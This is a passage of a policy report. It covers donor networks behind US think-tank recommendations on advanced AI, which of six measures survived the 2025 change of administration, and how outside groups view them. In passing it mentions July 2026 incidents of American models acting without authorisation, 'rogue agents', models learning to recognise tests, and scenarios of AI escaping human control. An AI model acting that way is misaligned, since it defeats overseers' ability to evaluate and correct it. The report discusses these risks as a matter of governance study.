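Matheny links more of these institutions than anyone else. He sat on Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI, founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and advised the Biden White House on technology before becoming head of RAND. He was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for a few months in 2023. Robert Work, the commission's vice-chairman, had earlier run CNAS.

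Some people who have worked for the donor, Open Philanthropy, have also served on the boards of AI companies. Helen Toner investigated its 2017 grant to CNAS, then helped to lead CSET and joined OpenAI's board. Luke Muehlhauser recommended several of its gifts to RAND and was on Anthropic's board in 2023.

The acknowledgements show smaller overlaps. CNAS thanked 12 people for comments on drafts. They included Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published Rosen and Covino's memo six months later, and CNAS's own Paul Scharre, whose work the 2020 grant had supported. RAND's report had two reviewers, both from RAND and neither on CNAS's list. RAND staff also took part in the FAS forum.

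Fellowships from the Horizon Institute for Public Service also pay for technology specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND and CSET. Pirate Wires found that most of President Biden's senior AI officials left government for universities and think tanks, and that some joined the AI industry.

One of the six measures, hiring more AI specialists into government, would directly benefit this network, because the organisations that train them would gain influence. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Ben Smith in an interview (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026) that regulators could later hire the kind of people whose work philanthropy supports. That is a reason to examine the recommendation carefully, but not to doubt that CAISI is short of staff.

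### The press investigations

The funding became a political issue in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

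One critic, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, thought congressional fellows shouldn't work on subjects where their funders have policy interests. Another, the Berkeley AI researcher Deborah Raji, feared that hypothetical catastrophes would draw attention away from existing problems such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought that licensing advanced AI would protect the leading companies from competition. Moskovitz had invested in one of them, Anthropic.

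Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. He said he hoped such fellowships would become unnecessary once government offices had their own experts. But Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the programme would consider candidates who shared the donor's interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that it valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called the idea of a financial motive "misguided" and argued that rules for frontier models would burden large companies and spare smaller ones.

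In December 2023, Politico reported on RAND's part in Biden's executive order on AI. The article, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), introduced its findings by describing RAND's ties to an influence network "backed by tech money". RAND's spokesman answered that RAND's job was to research important subjects and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

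In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also cited Politico's report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts. The letter is partisan and not entirely reliable. It mixes AI policy with accusations of censorship, calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, and lists Matheny as an Anthropic trustee although he had left that post in December 2023.

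Still, the letter and the Politico stories make a good case that RAND influenced the order, but a much weaker one that donors influenced RAND. Their closest evidence of donor influence is timing. In April 2023, the month of the $5.5 million gift, RAND's Jeff Alstott sent other policy groups a detailed proposal for licensing AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations.

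### The later attacks

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported that Matheny had brought a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, into the White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million by 2021, nearly all of CSET's funding. Buchanan helped design restrictions on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. He said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff.

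The conservative Bull Moose Project was less restrained in *The $43 Billion Machine*, which describes a political network that connects Moskovitz, other donors and Anthropic's staff. The headline figure is misleading because $37.8 billion of it is pledges and only $5.9 billion had been spent. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's article about the report deceptive.

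AI companies and investors are also paying to influence policy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations from them to political groups before the 2026 midterms, more than six times the RAND total given above. The companies don't all want the same rules. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that someone had probably paid more than 80 influencers to share mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Model Republic's publisher, the Midas Project, is itself a campaign group.

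The same problem arises in journalism, where the Tarbell Center pays for reporters to work in newsrooms, partly with money from the Future of Life Institute. The center's director told the Washington Examiner (*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*) that donors have no say over what these reporters write.

Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity would still have more to spend if Anthropic's value rose. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) describes a wider version of this problem. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate OpenAI's July incident, depends on a grant from Coefficient, and the next large donations to such groups may come from shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic. The money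 for scrutinising AI companies could therefore shrink if those companies lost much of their value.

### How money could shape a report

Donors could produce agreement in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence:

| What donors do | What we would expect to find | Evidence for these reports |
|---|---|---|
| Buy conclusions | Advice changes after a grant, or a donor alters a draft | No public example |
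| Support people who already agree | Authors held their views before the grant | Fairly strong |
| Choose the subject | Many reports on one subject, with varied conclusions | Strong |

Donors chose some of the subjects. Founders Pledge supports CNAS in developing "practical policy recommendations" to prepare the government for catastrophic AI threats, according to its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. A project with that description could have recommended different preparations, but it was unlikely to conclude that AI posed no danger worth preparing for.

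There is also good evidence that donors choose people whose work they already like. Good Ventures said it made its first gift to RAND partly because Open Philanthropy was impressed with Matheny's work at CSET and in the White House. The Washington Examiner, though generally critical of these arrangements, conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

A donor can create apparent agreement by choosing whom to fund, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 30 out of 100 researchers want the government to prepare for AGI, and that each researcher writes one report a year. Thirty percent of the reports would then recommend preparing. If a donor paid 20 of those 30 supporters to write four reports a year each, they would write 80, the other ten supporters would write 10, and the remaining 70 researchers would still write 70. Now 90 of the 160 reports, more than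 half, would recommend preparing, even though every researcher was writing what they believed.

Research on other subjects shows why it is hard to rule out that funding changes conclusions. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied comments on American regulations from 2003 to 2016. Soon after a company's foundation gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. The timing suggests that the donations didn't just reflect long-standing agreement, but the company might have chosen non-profits that were about to take its side anyway.

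Nobody has done a comparable study of reports on AGI. There are probably too few of them, and the grants often last several years, so before-and-after comparisons would be difficult. It would be better to compare researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Coefficient has chosen some AI projects through open calls for proposals, so it should have the records to try this.

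### Disagreement within networks and agreement between them

Coefficient also funds people who don't share its views. It gave $863,143 to a Princeton project under Arvind Narayanan, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*, a copy of the donor's records. Narayanan is one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI will soon transform everything. The project was to develop a test of how well AI can do AI research, a subject Coefficient cared about.

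Groups with opposed donors sometimes support the same measures. SCSP and the Future of Life Institute take opposite views of a race to AGI, yet SCSP's memo and the FAS report both mention technical staff, public compute and weight security. CNAS rejects the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, but its report and the FAS report share five of the six measures. The America First Policy Institute, which has close ties to President Trump, proposes a budget range for CAISI that includes CNAS's estimate.

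Political differences don't prove financial independence, though, because a left-leaning and a right-leaning institution can agree and still share a donor. Tallinn's donations reach RAND through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* lists a 2025 gift of about $1 million, but the site marks the entry as needing attention. The same fund has supported the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank.

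Licensing for advanced AI was the proposal that critics most associated with this network in 2023. Matheny and Scharre supported it, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it, even though Moskovitz had invested in the company. Licensing is not one of the six recurring measures, and in 2025 CNAS went no further than its contingency plan for compulsory testing. This counts against the view that donors dictated the list.

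But the authors may also have dropped recommendations they thought Congress would reject. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte called licensing "the wrong path" in April 2024, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. If other authors dropped recommendations for the same reason, their agreement partly reflects what politicians would accept.

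## Which recommendations survived the 2025 change of US administration?

Most of the six measures remained stated policy after President Trump succeeded President Biden, but the duties on AI companies that had supported two of them did not survive. Neither administration spent much on most of the measures.

Republicans such as Ted Cruz had attacked the network of donors and think tanks around Biden's AI policy. If the measures had depended on that network, the new administration should have dropped them along with Biden's order on AI. It kept them, which is some evidence that they did not depend on it. But a recommendation that binds nobody is easy to keep, so it helps to look at words, duties and resources separately.

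### What Biden's two documents required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defence, to make developers of very large models report to the government. They had to report:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process;
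- who held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm.

Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, those test results had to cover whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, or copy or spread itself.

The first threshold was 10²⁶ operations in training. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report its location and power. That is about 40,000 of the Blackwell chips planned for Solstice. At 35 percent of its top speed, such a cluster would reach the training threshold in about a month:

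10²⁶ / (0.35 × 10²⁰) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 33 days

The duty began during training, so officials would have heard about a large model even if its developer never meant to release it.

The order placed no comparable duty on companies for the other measures. It launched the talent surge and the NAIRR pilot, and gave NIST 270 days to write testing guidelines. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tests for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats.

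In October 2024 the Biden White House also issued a national security memorandum. It touched on all six measures but gave duties only to agencies. The AI Safety Institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before release, if the companies agreed. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The memorandum also told defence, energy and intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI when planning computing facilities, and told officials reviewing foreign investments to consider whether a deal would expose secrets about training or using powerful AI.

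Trump took office 88 days later, before any of those testing deadlines. His officials could therefore have let the work lapse without cancelling anything.

### From January to July 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That week he also ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The review covered the 2024 memorandum, because Biden had issued it to carry out part of the revoked order, but the memorandum formally stayed in force until June 2026.

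On 3 June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre kept much of the institute's job, remaining the companies' main government contact for testing, relying on voluntary agreements and testing for hacking, biological and chemical risks. It also took on assessing foreign models and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

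People disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness.

The list of risks supports Carvao more than the name does. The 2024 memorandum had called for tests of whether models could carry out malicious acts by themselves or automate the development of other dangerous models. The centre's new mandate focused on "demonstrable risks" and mentioned neither capability. It mentioned covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems, but the most serious incidents of July 2026 involved American models acting in ways their developers had not authorised.

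The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* followed on 23 July 2025. The president's science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the Secretary of State wrote it, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. Its proposals are called "recommended policy actions" and have none of the countdown deadlines that fill the 2024 memorandum. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, praised the section on testing frontier models but thought the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. CAISI could not turn its findings into rules itself because, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, it has no power to issue regulations.

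### The six measures before and after

In the three middle columns, "before" means Biden's two documents and "after" means the Action Plan and the months around it.

| Measure | Stated policy | Legal duty | Money or staff | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government talent | Kept | Before: tasks for agencies. After: recommendations | Before: over 150 recruits by March 2024. After: a hiring freeze and departures | About 500 Tech Force recruits; instructions to start a reserve |
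| Public compute | Kept | Before: tasks for agencies. After: recommendations | NAIRR relied heavily on contributed resources throughout | $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre; instructions to plan secure facilities |
| Evaluation | Kept, with a shorter list of risks | Before: companies had to report test results. After: none | Up to $10 million a year for the testing centre throughout | Same limit for 2026; the NSA decides which models to cover |
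| Weight security | Kept | Before: companies had to report their protections. After: none | No figure in the memorandum or the plan | Offers of government help to willing companies |
| Early state access | Vaguer | Voluntary for companies throughout | Mostly the same small team as evaluation | Voluntary 30-day review; one forced withdrawal |
| Alignment research | Kept under other names | Before: eight agencies had to prioritise it. After: a recommendation | No figure in the memorandum or the plan | AI Forge, with first-round grants of up to $1.5 million |

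The wording on early access weakened the most. The 2024 memorandum specified testing before release, whereas the Action Plan called for CAISI to evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with" their developers, without specifying when. The existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic still allowed testing before release.

The gap between words and resources is largest for talent. According to the Executive Office of the President, Biden's 2025 budget asked Congress for $70 million for chief AI officers and responsible use of AI, plus $40 million for technical staff, recruiting and training. The Action Plan told agencies to prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers, in the same year that many of the government's technical staff left.

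For the testing centre, money was not what changed, since Congress kept the same limit under both presidents.

### What the new government dropped

A list of survivors means little unless other proposals failed. Several did:

- **Compulsory reports from AI companies and cluster owners.** These ended with Biden's order.
- **Reports on foreign customers.** The order had told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreigners who trained large models on their machines.
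- **Tests for discrimination and loss of privacy.** The Action Plan instead recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity policies and climate change from NIST's guidelines on AI risk.
- **Easier entry for foreign experts.** The 2024 memorandum called this a national security priority. The Action Plan recommended no equivalent.

Testing for bias partly survived. Biden's officials had worried about discrimination, while Trump's worried about ideological slant, including Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese models.

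The first two items put burdens on companies, and the other two were closely associated with Biden's party. None of the six measures, as the Action Plan words them, has either problem. For example, Biden's order required companies to tell the government how they protected their weights. The plan kept the goal of weight security, but it would have the government help companies protect their weights without requiring them to prove that they were doing so.

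The Trump administration supported some compulsory rules. Its Action Plan proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary promises. The plan proposed no similar requirement for companies that train frontier models.

### The same proposals in new words

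Think tanks adapted quickly to the new administration. When the government asked for ideas for the Action Plan in early 2025, IFP submitted 12 recommendations, two of which can be compared with the language of the 2024 memorandum.

The Biden White House had wanted the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test the "safety, security, and trustworthiness of frontier AI models". IFP also gave AISI a role, under the heading "Reform AISI to focus on national security risks". The memorandum directed agencies to prioritise "research on AI safety and trustworthiness", while IFP asked for "R&D moonshots to solve AI reliability and security".

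The pairs show which words an author thought the new readers would accept. They do not show that IFP changed its mind, because the first half of each pair comes from a government. IFP also changed some of the substance. It wanted the institute to predict how new models would affect national security and to advise on matters such as export controls, which is a different job from writing safety guidance for developers.

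Much of what IFP proposed resembles measures in the plan: a large interpretability effort run through defence agencies, very secure data centres, and tests of both American and foreign models. Other groups had proposed similar measures, so the resemblance doesn't prove that IFP was responsible for their inclusion.

Rewording a recommendation did not always get it adopted. IFP presented immigration as a way to beat China and suggested a talent programme modelled on Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War. The plan still left out proposals to admit more foreign experts.

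### What happened after the Action Plan

The measures regained force in June 2026, under the same president. The Congressional Research Service noted that some tasks in that month's executive order resembled those in the order Trump had revoked, and that the new order relied on existing funds. The Treasury, for instance, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse it had to set up.

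Three days after that order, Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said the old memorandum had burdened the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the replacement gave agencies little guidance on how to protect the rights it mentioned.

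The replacement includes all six measures in some form and again sets deadlines. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to plan high-security advanced computing facilities. They had 120 days to begin setting up a reserve of outside experts, write standard testing methods and offer companies help with security, including staff vetting. The last of these deadlines passed on 3 October. The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritise research on "steerability", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, close to the usual meaning of alignment. All of the work depends on available funding, and some of the results will be classified, so outsiders may struggle to tell how much agencies have done.

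Early access to AI models returned with an additional purpose. Biden's memorandum called for it mainly so that testers could find dangers, while Trump's also calls for national-security staff to use the most advanced models "without delay".

Duties on companies also returned, but through contracts and for a different reason. Agencies must ensure that no supplier can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without approval. They must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Commanders have good reason not to let a supplier switch off a system during a war. But if a model began to behave dangerously, its developer might be the first to notice and would be unable to stop it alone.

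The testing centre also moved closer to the president, as IFP had suggested in 2025. In October, Reuters relayed a report that Lutnick had invited the White House science adviser and the national cyber director about six months earlier to help run it. IFP had hoped that White House interest would give the centre a clearer mission, but departures and silence about research still followed.

The White House now has a coordinator too, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He took over AI policy there in October and leads a task force with 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). Rosen and Covino had wanted Clayton's office to bring together the government's information on AI. The government has still preferred agreements to laws. In September it announced a voluntary safety pact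 with the industry, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

### How much does political survival prove?

This evidence comes from one change of government in one country. The outcomes for the six measures are not independent, because a few officials wrote the Action Plan as a single document. Both parties also wanted to stay ahead of China, so this change does not show whether measures useful for that goal would survive under a government that cared less about it.

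Britain is a partial second case, since its new Labour government shelved computing projects it inherited in 2024 and later revived the largest. Political support for public compute may therefore be less secure than the American table suggests, at least when the government has to spend its own money.

A recommendation's survival is also weak evidence that it is useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new government keeps 90 percent of useful recommendations and 80 percent of useless ones, because keeping them is easy. Someone who gave a recommendation even odds of being useful should raise that chance only to 53 percent after it survives. If the recommendation were instead a burdensome duty, which a new government would keep 40 percent of the time if it was useful and 10 percent if it was not, its survival would raise the chance to 80 percent. The duties that could have provided this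 stronger evidence disappeared in 2025.

AI also became much more capable during these years, but the timing of the changes helps separate its effect from that of politics. The losses came within days of Trump taking office, so politics is a more likely cause than advances in AI. Early access returned 17 months later, after Mythos Preview had alarmed officials. A change of party cannot explain that return, because Trump was president throughout.

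A measure that survived every election might still fail in some technological futures. Voluntary testing, which survived in 2025, would be of little use if models learned to recognise tests. Compulsory reporting did not survive, although it might help in several futures. If progress stalled, few new models would cross the threshold, so reporting would be a small burden. If a company automated its research in secret, officials could learn from its reports about an unreleased model that the present 30-day review would miss.

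Political survival also matters more for measures that take longer to work. An agency can test a model in a few weeks, but a highly secure data centre could take years to build and need the next president's support too.

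## Do people outside these networks recommend the same measures?

Of these measures, model evaluation has the widest support among groups with other politics, premises or funders, but nearly every group means something different by it. Some of these groups firmly oppose early state access.

Outside opinions are worth seeking because ten reports that share the same mistakes are little better than one.

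### How much ten reports are worth

Statisticians have a formula for the weight of n sources whose errors are related:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two sources. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. The result, n_eff, is the number of independent sources whose average would be equally reliable. For ten reports with a correlation of 0.5,

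n_eff = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

If each independent report in favour of a measure doubled the odds that the measure is sound, ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A set of reports equivalent to 1.8 independent ones would multiply them by about 3.5. Someone who started with even odds would end up 99.9 percent sure in the first case and 78 percent sure in the second.

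| Correlation between errors | Ten reports are worth | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

More reports of the same kind would add little evidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand would provide less evidence than two independent reports. But one more report with unrelated errors would double the odds again, from 3.5 to about 7.

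Nobody knows ρ for reports on AGI. It can't be estimated by counting how often the reports agree, since two careful authors may agree because both are right. Measuring shared mistakes would require knowing which recommendations were mistaken. The formula also assumes that every pair of reports is equally related, but RAND's exercise reports are more closely related to each other than to SCSP's memo.

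### Agreement between models

The ecologist Richard Levins had a similar problem with mathematical models of animal and plant populations. He explained in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that every such model simplifies and is therefore partly false. So he built several models with different, independent simplifications and trusted the conclusions they shared.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a conclusion only if at least one of them is true. If all of them are false, they may agree because they share a false assumption, and this is hard to rule out.

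Scenario planning has the same weakness. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users get around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Their recommendations include more expertise in government, protection for weights, and government auditors inside AI companies. They also list five assumptions behind the scenarios, for example that AI could speed up its own development and that capabilities could improve faster than methods of control. They argue that the government should prepare even if only some of these are true. That is reasonable, but because the scenarios share assumptions, a measure that helps in all three hasn't passed three independent tests.

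Many reports on AGI also share the assumptions that advances in capability will quickly change the balance of power, that the government will use its new abilities carefully, and that preparation can make continued development acceptably safe. Outsiders who reject one of these assumptions are the most informative.

### Different politics, similar aims

The America First Policy Institute differs politically from most of the other institutions compared earlier. According to Axios' *America First Policy Institute's "100-year plan" for Trumpism* (2025), its founders in 2021 included two people who later joined President Trump's cabinet. The America First Policy Institute (2025) announced a three-year, $10 million AI programme without naming its donors.

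*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) nevertheless makes familiar recommendations. It asks Congress to give CAISI $50–100 million a year and proposes a part-time reserve of technologists. It also calls for secure data centres with the equivalent of at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, perhaps within 18 months. As evidence of the shortage of computing power, Mahmood reports that US Central Command acquired 28 H100s in 2025, and that its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks.

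This agreement crosses party lines, but it isn't fully independent. Mahmood worked part-time at RAND during law school. He cites Nevo on data-centre security and SCSP's Ylli Bajraktari on the shortage of government compute. IFP later cited the institute's budget figure beside its own. Mahmood also shares SCSP's aim of winning a race with China. His support shows that the measures can appeal to Trump's allies, but it is weaker evidence that they would work if the race mattered less than he thinks.

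### Critics of the shared assumptions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that capability sets the pace of AI's effects. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will take much longer to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that even electricity and the internet were "normal" technologies in this sense. The newer piece groups many AI chief executives with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both expect superintelligence to remove these obstacles.

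If they are right, a lead of a few months in building models is worth less, and so is the security of model weights that protects that lead. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on restricting access. They treat alignment as only one defence among many and call resilience the most neglected. They are also setting up evaluations that use long, messy tasks, such as original AI research, to measure how fast AI might transform research rather than whether a model could help a terrorist. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced.

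The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, rejects the assumption that preparation can make continued development safe enough. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four paths:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to build superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
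| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are MIRI's own judgements, and it considers every path except the halt unacceptable. But because too few people support a halt now, it mainly asks governments to build an "Off Switch", the ability to monitor, evaluate and stop dangerous AI projects. It argues that even people who doubt that AI will escape control should want this, because it would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous models.

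MIRI opposes the US government project, but it notes that work on stopping the spread of AI technology and measuring what different developers can do would help both that project and a halt. Its view is therefore better evidence for evaluation and weight security than another endorsement from someone who wants the project to succeed. However, MIRI is not fully independent of these networks' donors, since Open Philanthropy used to fund it.

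Even so, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* identifies a path where very strong security could do harm. If rival states rely on threats of sabotage, developers need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that a rival can't see their progress and interrupt it. A data centre that no foreign state could penetrate would prevent a rival from doing either. MIRI doesn't recommend this path, but a government that ended up on it might regret having built such a centre.

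MIRI's position on alignment research is also less encouraging than that of most supporters, because it thinks the necessary research may take decades.

### Critics of government power

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and often criticises the industry, objects to the security framing itself. Its announcement of *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race and of "existential risk" has become an excuse for rushing military AI into use, often without meeting the safety standards that apply to nuclear systems. The report adds that this lets technologists make life-or-death decisions that belong to governments and legislatures. Hiring more experts from AI companies would not answer that objection and might make the problem worse.

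Even so, the AI Now Institute wants more testing. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, researcher Heidy Khlaaf describes independent assessment as a long-standing requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She wants assessors to check whether a system is secure and fit for its intended use, whereas CAISI mostly tests what a model could help an attacker do. An unreliable model that was bad at hacking could therefore cause little concern at CAISI and still fail the assessment Khlaaf wants.

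The libertarian Cato Institute did not at first address the six measures. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in March 2025, *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information* (Mittelsteadt, 2025) covered only ideological bias and tariffs. The tariff argument concerns compute, but only private compute. Mittelsteadt argues that a tariff could delay new data centres because American factories supply only a fifth of the country's power transformers and buyers were waiting 120 to 210 weeks for them. The comment is only four pages long, so its omission of the six measures is weak evidence that Cato opposed them.

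Cato's later opposition is explicit. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, describes the handling of Fable 5 as "a licensing system in disguise". He dislikes how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but thinks the agency at least has to make technical decisions under rules set by Congress. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do.

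In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), Londoño argues that tests can't build public trust if outsiders don't know the criteria or the results. He accepts secrecy for details that would help an attacker. His objection is serious for an arrangement that relies on classified tests, but it matters less if officials use the results only to warn software companies about flaws.

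Other free-market groups are more supportive. The James Madison Institute opposes giving the government coercive power over models but supports CAISI's voluntary testing. A scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics says in its *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* that the June order got important things right, but warns that the order's review could become a barrier that favours established companies.

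Europe has gone further than any of these groups on evaluation. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* points out that the European Union's AI Act, unlike the American order, requires evaluations of advanced models. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A legislature with different priorities has therefore put two of the six measures into law. But the Act leaves most of the testing to the developers, so it is no substitute for government testers.

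### Who supports what

The table covers the five American groups with the most distinct positions. A dash means the works discussed here take no clear position, not that they oppose the measure.

| Measure | America First Policy Institute | Kapoor and colleagues | MIRI | AI Now Institute | Cato Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government talent | Supports: people to buy, install and forecast AI | – | Needed for an Off Switch | Wants legislatures, not technologists, to decide | – |
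| Public compute | Supports: secure chips for sensitive work | – | Opposes a government race; wants chips monitored | Criticised NAIRR in 2021 | – |
| Evaluation | Supports: security risks and foreign models | Supports: long, open-ended tasks | Supports: grounds for stopping a project | Supports: fitness for military use | Wants public criteria and results |
| Weight security | Supports | Wants defences beyond it | Supports, with one exception | – | – |
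| Early state access | Supports voluntary testing | – | Wants governments to monitor projects | Opposes rushed military use | Opposes the 2026 arrangement |
| Alignment research | – | One defence among many | Supports, but it may take decades | Criticises industry-led safety work | – |

Recommendations for government talent are less common here than in the earlier comparison, where they appeared in every complete row. Only the America First Policy Institute asks for it directly. The others may assume it, since someone has to run MIRI's Off Switch or publish the criteria Londoño wants.

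People disagree about public compute partly because they are discussing different proposals. Mahmood wants chips for classified work, whereas Stanford HAI asked the government to fund NAIRR for universities, start-ups and public bodies. AI Now argued in 2021 that NAIRR could strengthen the large technology companies by relying on their clouds. Someone could consistently support Mahmood's data centres and oppose NAIRR, or the reverse.

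### Does vague wording produce the agreement?

All five groups could probably accept the least specific recommendation, that somebody independent should test advanced AI. Only the America First Policy Institute and MIRI clearly support having a government agency test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Those two would disagree about letting the agency stop a model that failed, because MIRI wants there to be a power to stop dangerous projects and Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, praised the June order for keeping testing voluntary.

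Endorsements of a vaguely worded measure are weak evidence that it is sound, even when they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of authors would endorse such a measure if it were sound, and 90 percent would endorse it if it were not, because it is hard to object to. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds that the measure is sound by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by only 1.7, less than the 3.5 from ten closely related reports in the earlier example.

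"Resilience" shows how far this can go. According to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500 percent in a year, and the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". The word covers very different work:

- Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, are concerned with AI in critical infrastructure.
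- IFP wants better defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.
- Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026) emphasises human agency and changes to institutions.
- RAND's Rideout strategy calls for an AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict.

The same word appears in recommendations almost everywhere, but it can mean power stations, vaccines, schools or data centres, and a finance minister would have to choose between these before funding it.

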